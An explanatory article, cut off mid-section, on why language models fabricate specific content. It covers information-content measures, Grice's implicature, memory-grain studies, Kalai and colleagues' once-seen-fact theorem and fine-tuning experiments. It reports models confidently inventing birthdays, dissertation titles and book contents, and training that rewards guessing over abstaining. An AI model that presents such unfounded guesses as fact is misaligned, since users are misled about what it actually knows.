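# How language models answer requests for specific content they cannot reliably know

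## What it means to ask for something specific, and the answers a model can give

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them for specific content, meaning a particular fact, passage or detail, such as the date of a treaty, the exact words of a quotation, the argument of one chapter, or the contents of a file they have just attached. Even a well-written general account of the subject does not answer such a request.

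A model that lacks the requested content can usually still produce a fluent answer. That answer may be a fabrication, which is content the model presents as fact, or as the contents of a source, without an adequate basis. The press and much of the research literature call this "hallucination". The model can instead give an answer so general that it would fit almost any book or person, soften a guess with a word like "likely", give a broader answer that it has grounds for, or reply "I don't know".

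Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. It incidentally picks up facts, which are stored across billions of adjusted numbers, but it keeps no library of the original pages to consult. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the answers that people or grading programs prefer. This stage mostly shapes how the model answers, including the length, the tone, and whether it ever answers that it doesn't have the information. Once in use, the model can also draw on text or images in the conversation, such as search results or an attached file.

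### Three ways the content can be missing

Suppose a user asks what one chapter of a book says, and the model does not have the chapter's contents. It could lack them for three quite different reasons.

The fact may have been rare in training. The book exists, but few web pages discuss it, so the model learned little or nothing about it in pretraining. The question has a true answer, and the model may well have stored part of it.

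The requested content may not exist. The user may be asking about the fourth chapter of a book that has only three, or may have misremembered the title, and no such book was ever published. More training text would not supply the contents, so the model should correct the mistake in the question.

A request may also refer to a document that never reached the model. The user may have tried to attach a scan of a chapter and the upload failed, or the software may have passed along the file's name without its text. The chapter exists, and the user may have it open, but the model can't read it. It is more useful for the model to tell the user that the text is missing and ask for the file again than to give a general "I'm not sure."

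The same typed question can involve a rare fact, a nonexistent thing, or a missing file, and the best available answer differs for each. If the fact is rare, the model can give some supported information. If the thing doesn't exist, the model can say so. If the file is missing, the model can ask the user to resend it.

### One request, six answers

Here is a constructed example. The book, its author and every answer below are made up.

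Harold Penwick, a retired librarian, published *The Lending Parish* with a small regional press in 1958. He argues that village libraries should stop fining readers for late returns. Chapter 4 addresses three objections: that fines pay for rebinding worn books, that county auditors treat a late book as lost stock unless somebody has recorded a fine, and that readers on outlying farms, who depend on a fortnightly van, would wait longer for popular titles. A user asks a model for the three objections in chapter 4, with no file attached and no web search available. The model's pretraining data included only one text about the book, a short notice in a library journal that gave Penwick's thesis and mentioned that he answers the worry about lost income.

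| Kind of answer | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Correct detail | "Penwick raises three objections: fines pay for rebinding, auditors count unfined late books as lost, and readers who rely on the van would wait longer." |
| Invented detail | "Penwick raises three objections: borrowers would grow careless, librarians would lose authority, and ratepayers would resent paying for other people's lateness." |
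| Invented detail with "likely" | "Penwick likely raises three objections: borrowers would grow careless, librarians would lose authority, and ratepayers would resent paying for other people's lateness." |
| Generic answer | "Chapter 4 considers practical, financial and ethical objections to the author's proposal and responds to each in turn." |
| Broader answer the model can support | "The book argues that village libraries should stop fining late readers, and one objection it answers is that they would lose income." |
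| Abstention that marks the limit | "I know that the book argues against late fines and answers a worry about lost income. I don't know what chapter 4 says, so I can't list its three objections." |

With the information it has, this model could give the correct detail only by luck. A correct guess would still be a fabrication as defined above, because the definition depends on the model's basis for the content, not on whether the content is true. A model that had been trained on the chapter could give the same words with good reason.

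The invented objections are hard to catch because they are roughly what anyone would expect an opponent of free lateness to say. Adding "likely" doesn't change the fact that all three are invented. Whether such a word matches the model's actual confidence is a separate question.

The generic answer and the supported one look alike at a glance because both avoid the three objections, but somebody who had never heard of Penwick could have written the generic one. The supported answer required information about this book. The abstention includes that same information and also states where it ends.

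### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers mix claims the model has good grounds for with claims it does not, often in the same sentence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". This sentence states a nationality, a profession and a date, and a model might be sure of the year but not the day. Researchers therefore split answers into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them one at a time. The share of claims that are true or supported is the answer's factual precision.

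A speaker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the share of their claims that turn out true. For example, about 60% of the claims they give a 60% chance should be true. Someone who knows very little can still be perfectly calibrated if they attach a suitably low number to every guess. It is also not always clear what a stated confidence refers to. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that "I think there is an 80% chance" may report how sure the model is without meaning that such answers are right 80% of the time.

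Neither check penalizes an answer for being uninformative. The generic answer about Penwick's chapter might get full marks for factual precision, and a model could rightly have high confidence in it. Evaluating these answers therefore also requires measuring how much information a claim contains.

### Measuring how much a claim says

Goren and colleagues do this by counting. Take the claim "Alan Turing was born in London" and remove Turing. What remains is a condition, "born in London", that some people meet and most do not. The fewer who meet it, the more the claim narrows the field. For a claim c the information is

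I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities fitting the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

The logarithms come from information theory. If every person is equally likely to be the one in question, the uncertainty about who it is (the entropy) equals the logarithm of the number of people. The formula gives the proportion of that uncertainty that the claim removes. Any logarithm base works because it cancels in the division.

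For the counts, the study queried Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It held 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 matched "born in London". With logarithms to base 10, that gives

I(born in London) = 1 − 4.308 / 7.092 ≈ 0.39

"Born in England" matched 135,340 people:

I(born in England) = 1 − 5.131 / 7.092 ≈ 0.28

The claim "is a person" fits everyone in the set, so the two logarithms are equal and the score is 0. A claim that fits exactly one person scores 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

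The scale is easier to understand as a count of yes-or-no questions. Singling out one person among 12.35 million takes about 23.6 questions if each one halves the remaining field. "Born in London" replaces about 9.2 of those questions, and "born in England" replaces about 6.5. Because each question halves the field, London does not score six times as high as England, even though the data includes fewer than a sixth as many people born there.

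Nobody has such counts for the arguments of obscure books, but made-up numbers show how the measure would sort the six answers. Suppose a million books argue for some proposal, and 900,000 of them deal with practical, financial and ethical objections. The generic answer then scores about 0.01. If fifty books argue against library fines and respond to the worry about lost income, the supported broader answer scores about 0.72. The model declines to list the objections in both answers, yet their scores differ greatly. The correct detail fits only Penwick's book and scores 1.

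If five books raise exactly the objections about carelessness, authority and ratepayers, the invented answer scores about 0.88, well above the supported one. I(c) measures how far a claim narrows the possibilities, whether or not the claim is true, so "born in London" scores 0.39 even when said of somebody born in Leeds. A high score is good only if the claim is also true or supported, so the measure has to be combined with a check on correctness.

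Goren and colleagues acknowledge that treating all entities as equally likely is a simplification. They use Wikidata as the best available stand-in for true totals, which nobody can obtain. For example, a person whose entry lacks a birthplace is included in the 12.35 million but not in the London count. The researchers' comparison with web research and human judgment supports using this proxy in their own experiments, on biographies and similar factual text, but they do not offer it as a universal definition of information.

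Jiang and colleagues describe the same scale in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might be. A precise claim commits the speaker to a small set of worlds, a vaguer claim to a larger set, and a plain refusal to answer leaves every world open. "I don't know" is therefore the vaguest answer on their account. This seems right about the subject matter, but it omits what the answer conveys about the speaker. A user who is told "I don't know what chapter 4 says" learns nothing about Penwick's objections but does learn to look elsewhere.

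### What vagueness tells a listener

When people talk, a vague answer can convey that the speaker doesn't know, even if the speaker never says so. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He starts from the idea that talk is normally cooperative and that speakers follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires. Under the maxim of Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or what they lack adequate evidence for. Sometimes a speaker cannot satisfy both maxims.

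In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice gives the example of two people planning a trip through France. Both know that one of them would like to visit a friend if the detour is not too long. That person asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows that the listener needs more information than this, but nothing suggests a refusal to help. The only explanation left is that the speaker lacks adequate evidence to name a town, so the listener concludes that the speaker does not know which town it is. Grice calls a message conveyed this way, by the act of saying something rather than by the words themselves, an implicature.

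The inference depends on what the listener can assume the speaker knows. Grice also imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy student and praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader wants more than this and knows the teacher could say more, since the student is his own pupil. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down.

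In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002), the University of Haifa psychologists Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer tested whether people choose their level of detail the way the holiday example supposes. They asked 40 students 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as when Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. The students answered each question twice, once with a narrow range (three years, for Becker) and once with a wide one (ten years). They then went back and picked which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

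They chose the narrow answer 41% of the time and the wide one 59%. If they had cared only about being right, they would have always chosen the wide answer and been right 75% of the time. Always choosing the narrow answer would have made them right 32% of the time. With the choices they made, they were right 59% of the time. Those choices were not random, since the narrow answer was right half the time when they chose it but would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the wide one.

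In a second experiment, 32 students also rated their confidence in every answer. Confidence in the narrow answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, while always predicting "wide" would have been right for 70%. This pattern fits a simple rule of giving the most precise answer you are sure enough of. A third experiment varied the payment for narrow answers. A correct narrow answer earned five shekels on some questions and two on others, while a correct wide answer always earned one and a wrong answer always cost one. Students gave narrow answers to 29% of the high-paying questions and 19% of the low-paying ones, and the estimated confidence they required for a narrow answer fell from 74% to 58% when precision paid more. The narrow answers they chose to give were also less accurate at the higher rate, with 45% correct compared with 65% at the lower rate.

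People give more detail when they are more confident, but their confidence is only a rough guide to whether they are right. In Goldsmith and colleagues' second experiment, when students called an answer certain, it was correct only 69% of the time if it was narrow and 81% of the time if it was wide.

The rule also breaks down when people know very little. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008), 24 students answered 40 questions, half moderate and half very hard, using any range they liked. They were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given the limits of their own knowledge. The students did not widen their hard answers enough to make them as safe as the rest, as the rule strictly requires: 37% of the hard answers were correct, against 63% of the moderate ones. Overconfidence explains only part of this gap, because the students themselves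 rated their hard answers as less likely to be right (60% on average, against 71%) and still chose not to widen them further.

Ackerman and Goldsmith favor the explanation that people also hold themselves to a minimum of usefulness. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* was released could safely answer "between 1880 and 1970", but would sound ridiculous. When people know too little to give an answer that is both safe and useful, many risk being wrong. When another experiment in the series offered "don't know" as an option, students used it for 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones. Grice's listener is usually right to infer from a person's vague answer that the speaker has run out of firm knowledge, but a precise answer may come from someone who was embarrassed to be vague.

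Vague answers from a language model may not even tend to indicate that it lacks the detail. A model may have the detail and leave it out because post-training favored short summaries or because the company running the service instructed it to be brief, whereas the listener in the France example assumes that the speaker would have named the town if possible. The model may also have no information at all. A speaker who says "somewhere in the South of France" implies that they don't know the town, but they still assert a region, and the listener assumes they have evidence for it. A user could reasonably make a similar assumption about the generic answer on Penwick and conclude that the model has some acquaintance with chapter 4 but has forgotten the particulars, when the answer is based on no information about the chapter.

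A precise answer isn't a reliable sign of knowledge either, because models don't always become vague when they lack evidence. In earlier work that Goren and colleagues discuss, Yona and colleagues found that models tend to be overly specific.

A developer can add the missing link between a model's confidence and the level of detail in its answers. Selective abstraction does this by replacing each doubtful claim with the most specific version that clears a set confidence threshold, which is very nearly the students' rule. Even then, a reader who sees "born in England" cannot tell whether the system held back a doubtful "London" or was only being brief, so Goren and colleagues recommend transparency, in high-stakes uses, about when a system has reduced the detail. The abstention in the Penwick example makes the limit of the model's knowledge explicit, while Grice's traveler leaves the listener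 to work it out.

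## Why models guess at facts that were rare in their training text

Models sometimes guess an exact answer even when the request allows them not to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

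The researchers also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Llama also gave wrong titles, and they placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007, respectively.

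Six answers are too few to show how often models guess. The paper's main contribution is a mathematical argument that pretraining pushes a model toward such guesses even if the training text contains no mistakes.

### Valid outputs and errors

Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts a model could produce into valid outputs and errors. When someone asks for a birthday, the correct date and "I don't know" are both valid, while a wrong date is an error. A misspelled greeting is also an error. They assume that all training text is valid. Real training text contains falsehoods, so they expect real error rates to be higher than their theory requires.

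The goal of pretraining is for a model's probabilities to match how often each text occurs in the source of the training data. A model could easily avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating random documents from its training text, but neither would meet that goal. A model that matched the source perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training text. The theory is about models that fit the source well after seeing a limited sample of it.

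### The "Is it valid?" test

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of labeling it as valid or as an error, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. In this problem, half the texts are valid and come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random.

Nobody has to train a chatbot on this test, because any language model can already take it. The model assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above a certain threshold, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise it counts as an error. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

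generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid outputs / number of errors) − δ

The generated error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items it sorts wrongly. Someone who cannot tell valid texts from errors at all gets half the items wrong, and doubling that gives an error rate of 100%.

The ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%.

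The last term, δ (delta), measures a weak form of miscalibration. For the group of texts that the model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from the group and how often they occur in the source. Calibration here concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, which can differ from the confidence its words express. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If the model gave the whole group too much or too little probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions, and pretraining keeps making improvements of this kind.

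To see why the inequality holds, first suppose that the model gives some error a probability above the threshold. It then generates that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. Now suppose that the model gives some valid texts probabilities below the threshold, and that these texts make up 30% of the source. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so most of it must be errors.

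### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality applies to any kind of error, but models rarely misspell words and often get obscure dates wrong, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and dates such as birthdays do not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares this to sorting photos of pets. With millions of labeled photos, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos would let it work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

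Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts as facts whose correct answers are random and independent of one another, so knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. In their proof, if a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, someone could redraw it at random after training without changing the model. On average, the model can therefore do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one.

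The next step is to estimate how many of the facts people might ask about are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Removing a random observation from the sample and treating it as the next to arrive shows why. It will be new to the remaining sample only if it was the only one of its kind.

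Here is an example with invented counts. A body of training text contains 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, about 310 different people.

| People | Statements about each | Total statements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

The once-seen share is 20%, because 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements are about people who appear only once. Those people make up about 65% of everyone mentioned, but the share is a proportion of statements. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people this text never mentions. If a pretrained model is asked about people in the same proportions and imitates the source by always giving a date, it will have no basis for about 20% of its answers. Almost all of those answers will be false, since a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

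The exact theorem subtracts some allowances from the once-seen share. With at least 99% probability,

generated error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and ln is the natural logarithm. The term with N allows for luck in which statements ended up in the training text. For 1,000 statements it comes to about 2.4, or 240%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a sample as small as the one in the table. With 100 million statements in the same proportions, the allowance shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points and the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, minus δ.

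The theorem allows the model to memorize every once-seen birthday, because the once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every stated birthday, abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the once-seen share, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate for all calibrated models.

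Actual models have trouble even with facts that appear in their training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Kandpal and colleagues showing that a model's accuracy on a question rises strongly with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing involved. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that larger models still do much worse on rare facts than on common ones. A model may therefore fail on many rare facts that, according to the theorem, it could memorize.

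### A test with controlled repetition

Kalai and Vempala first proved the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for models that write without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, using 10,000 film entries that each listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of facts seen only once by changing how often entries repeated.

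As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the once-seen share, so a false-entry rate well below that share is consistent with it.

The researchers then fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training, and the rate of false statements in the model's free writing fell by roughly 40%. But in the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition raised the rate, and early repetition cut it by only 8–10%.

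This method would probably do little for someone who asks about a particular person. Miao and Kearns think it works by steering the model toward facts it has learned well, which is possible only when the prompt leaves the subject open. When they tested recall with prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, while ordinary training kept slowly improving it.

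### What the theorem leaves open

The lower bound applies to pretrained models with a small δ. A model can avoid the errors by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what these cover and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never fabricates, but its outputs don't match the source's probabilities, so its δ is large. The researchers therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable for all language models.

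Adding more "I don't know" answers to the pretraining text would not be enough by itself. The theorem already allows for them, and a calibrated model would abstain as often as that text does, whether or not this matches the gaps in its own knowledge. Post-training can change this behavior, but DeepSeek-V3 and the three chatbots had all been through it and still guessed. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to tests that reward guessing over abstaining.

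The once-seen share also doesn't explain every fabrication. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply it to several kinds of fact. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the once-seen share is about zero and the theorem predicts no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low once-seen share, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. Yet models have often invented references. The researchers suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. By the same reasoning, the once-seen share may explain the wrong birthdays for Kalai better than the wrong dissertation titles, since a dissertation title probably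 appears in several places.

Many requests are also for content that is only partly arbitrary. Someone who knows that Penwick's book opposes library fines could guess that one objection to its argument concerns lost income, whereas Kalai's career gives no clue to his birthday. The theorem for arbitrary facts gives no minimum error rate for questions whose answers the model can partly infer.

### Innovation and hallucination

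In the original theorem, a model hallucinates because it is calibrated and its training text has gaps. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement not in its training text. Like Kalai and Vempala, they study models that write without a prompt. They assume that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

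All the training text is true in this setting, so a false statement must be an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse almost always holds. If a model innovates at all, the probability that it also hallucinates is at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of statements missing from the training text. With invented values of one million for K and one trillion for U, that probability is at least 99.9999%. Another of their theorems implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the innovations from the model in this example are false.

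Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops innovating. The example of the database with a calculator is consistent with this if all its outputs, including "I don't know", count as training text.

Under these two assumptions alone, Kalai and Vempala's guarantee weakened as the training text grew, which left open whether enough text could eliminate hallucination. They could remove this dependence only by adding a third assumption. Das and Srivastava's new result removes it without that assumption. However, when they state the result in terms of how much is missing from the training text, they have to divide that amount by K + 1, so the guaranteed error rate is minuscule if there are a million true statements. The version that uses the innovation rate is much stronger, but it requires knowing how often the model innovates.

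Das and Srivastava experimented only with simple models that predict each word from the few before it. In models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, the human and AI judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether its claims were true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship between the two rates holds for modern language models.

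The assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true is also unrealistic for many useful answers. For example, "She was born in the 1870s" may be missing from the training text but follow from a birth date that appears there.

### Why a model may know the decade but not the date

A model that knows nothing about a person gains little by guessing a birth decade instead of a birthday, even though a decade covers more than 3,600 dates. If it picks one of ten decades at random, it is still wrong nine times out of ten. In the invented example, guessing decades for the unseen 20% would lower the overall error rate only from nearly 20% to about 18%. The theorem would no longer guarantee any errors, because with only nine wrong answers per question, the allowance would rise from 2/364 to 2/9, or 22%, which is larger than the once-seen share.

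The decade of a person's birth is much easier to know when more of the training text provides evidence for it. Every page that gives the full date or only the year also supports the decade. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), a program works out from "14 March 1879" that the person was born in spring 1879, in the 1870s and in the nineteenth century, without looking anything up. A person's exact birth date might appear in one obituary while a dozen pages support the decade.

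Other facts about someone's life can also suggest the decade they were born in. A person who finished a doctorate in 2001 was quite likely born in the 1970s. The decade is therefore not arbitrary in Kalai and colleagues' sense, and a model can learn such patterns from other people's biographies.

Kalai and colleagues give "Sometime in autumn" as a less specific alternative to "September 30" when stating a person's birthday. Autumn covers about 90 dates, but a typical biography contains hardly any clue to the season of birth other than the birthday itself. A model that has learned nothing about the birthday therefore has only about a one-in-four chance of naming the right season, even if it has good evidence for the decade of birth.

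A model can have grounds for a broader claim and still not make it. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona et al., 2024) includes an example in which a model gives an incorrect full date instead of a less detailed answer.

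## Why the guess resembles a typical answer

The once-seen share helps predict how often a model will get rare facts wrong, but not what its wrong answers will look like. Those answers are usually plausible because of the way training scores predictions. For example, a model guessing about a paper it doesn't know will usually describe an ordinary method and result.

### The best prediction without the answer

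Pretraining penalizes each prediction based on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. This penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25% and 6.6 bits for 1%. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss.

For example, a model might know only the title of a paper, "Evening Screen Use and Sleep in Adolescents", and have to predict how the researchers collected their data. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows the methods of papers with similar titles and three predictions the model could make.

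| Method | Share of similar papers | Prediction that matches the shares | Equal probabilities | Near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 60% | 60% | 25% | 97% |
| Sleep trackers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Laboratory recordings | 10% | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Interviews | 5% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| Average loss | | 1.49 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.68 bits |

When the input does not identify the answer, a model minimizes its average loss by giving each possible answer a probability equal to its share of the answers to similar inputs. If the question is what a particular paper reports, an answer like "teapots" gets almost no probability because similar papers never report it.

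The user sees only one answer from the distribution. If the software always picks the most probable method, it answers "questionnaires" and is right 60% of the time. If it picks a method at random in proportion to the probabilities, it is right about 44% of the time. In a longer answer, the model also fits each new detail to those already written, so a questionnaire study gets a sample size that is normal for questionnaire studies. The description is coherent but probably wrong in at least one detail. Five independent details, each with a 60% chance of being right, have only an 8% chance of all being right.

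Some distributions have no clear peak. Birthdays, for example, are spread almost evenly over the year, so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has no typical date to give. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers for Kalai's birthday, though all were valid calendar dates.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed a small model learning to make this kind of prediction. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. Early in training, the model learned how common each value was across the population. Its loss then equaled that of an ideal predictor that knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The loss stayed at that level for a while before the model began to link names to facts, and this plateau lasted longer when there were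 more people to learn.

In the same experiment, once the model had learned facts about individuals, it became overconfident about people it had never seen, putting too much probability on particular wrong values, though it was still less confident about them than about people in its training data. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that the loss covers only people in the training text, so training doesn't directly correct the model's predictions for new names. This limits the account above, because a fabricated answer can be of a typical kind and still come with more confidence than the frequencies justify.

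### How fine-tuning sets the default

Post-training can change what a model falls back on when it lacks the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. When an example concerns something the model learned in pretraining, the model can lower its loss by linking the question to that knowledge. When it doesn't, the model has little to link to, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. The researchers call this an intelligent "blind guess":

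P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i, either a target answer or a reward, and L is the loss. When the signals are target answers, P_unf is the distribution of those answers, like the matching prediction in the table. The guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns this guess from its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and defaults to it when a user asks something unfamiliar.

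To test this, they varied what the unfamiliar examples taught and kept the other training details fixed. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%.

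One version of the model learned from examples whose target letters were spread evenly over A to D. Another version learned from familiar examples with the same even spread, but its unfamiliar examples had targets that were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both versions favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first version drifted toward 25% for each letter and the second drifted toward 50% B and 50% C, whatever the correct letter was. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so a difference in pretrained knowledge cannot explain the different guesses.

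The researchers also fine-tuned three versions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model answered it wrong in more than six of 12 samples.

| Target answers in fine-tuning | Behavior as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
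| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstained |

The version of the model that fabricated answers had been trained only on correct ones. From them it learned to answer questions outside its knowledge with something of the right form. The number of "I don't know" examples mattered less than whether they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge.

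Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the answers a model tries that earn a high reward. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in another. A random guess among four choices earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model increasingly guessed at random in the first version and abstained in the second.

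Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to supply the rewards, and reward models also have defaults. The researchers trained some to judge whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones, and when all the unfamiliar answers in the data were wrong, it gave them low scores.

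This matters for long answers, where checking every fact during training is slow and expensive. Kang and colleagues trained models to write short biographies and plot summaries, using two kinds of reward model. They trained the standard one on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama 2 7B could not recognize as true, and the "conservative" one on Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false. FActScore, an automated fact-checker, supplied the correct labels for both and graded the final models.

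| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| With standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true claims as the one trained only on examples, and far fewer false ones, so its advantage didn't come simply from writing less.

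Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single task, unlike how general assistants are trained. Direct replications on newer models are hard to find.

In the nearest recent work, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested a related idea. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed level when the training data included only known facts.

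Even a million new facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, while new facts about name-like strings caused much more. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new names interfere with similar ones already stored. If the model had simply learned to answer whether or not it knew, any unknown facts should have done similar damage. Some errors after fine-tuning therefore come from damaged knowledge, not from a learned default. This does not contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied questions that the model could not answer in the first place.

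### The question shapes the guess

Kang and colleagues' formula gives one guess for all unfamiliar questions, which is adequate when every answer is a letter from A to D. An assistant that handles many kinds of questions needs a default guess for each kind. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four open models with seven or eight billion parameters 3,000 questions about invented subjects. When the models guessed, they often gave an answer of the kind requested. For example, they placed the star Bolo-03459 in the constellation Scorpius and Tedoso Hall in the United States.

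The researchers also checked 13,960 answers about real subjects that did not match the reference answer. About 81% were plausible for the question, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. Some of these may have been correct, because a question about someone's occupation, for example, can have several correct answers.

The models guessed more readily about some relations than others. Lu and colleagues suggest that this depends on how simply a model can convert its internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. A score for this simplicity correlated with the rate of invented answers in all four models (0.58 to 0.84). But some relations have fewer common answers than others, which could also make guessing easier. When the researchers adjusted for the effective number of possible answers, the association was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09),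 so a default toward common answers could explain part of it.

### Signals of a known or unknown name

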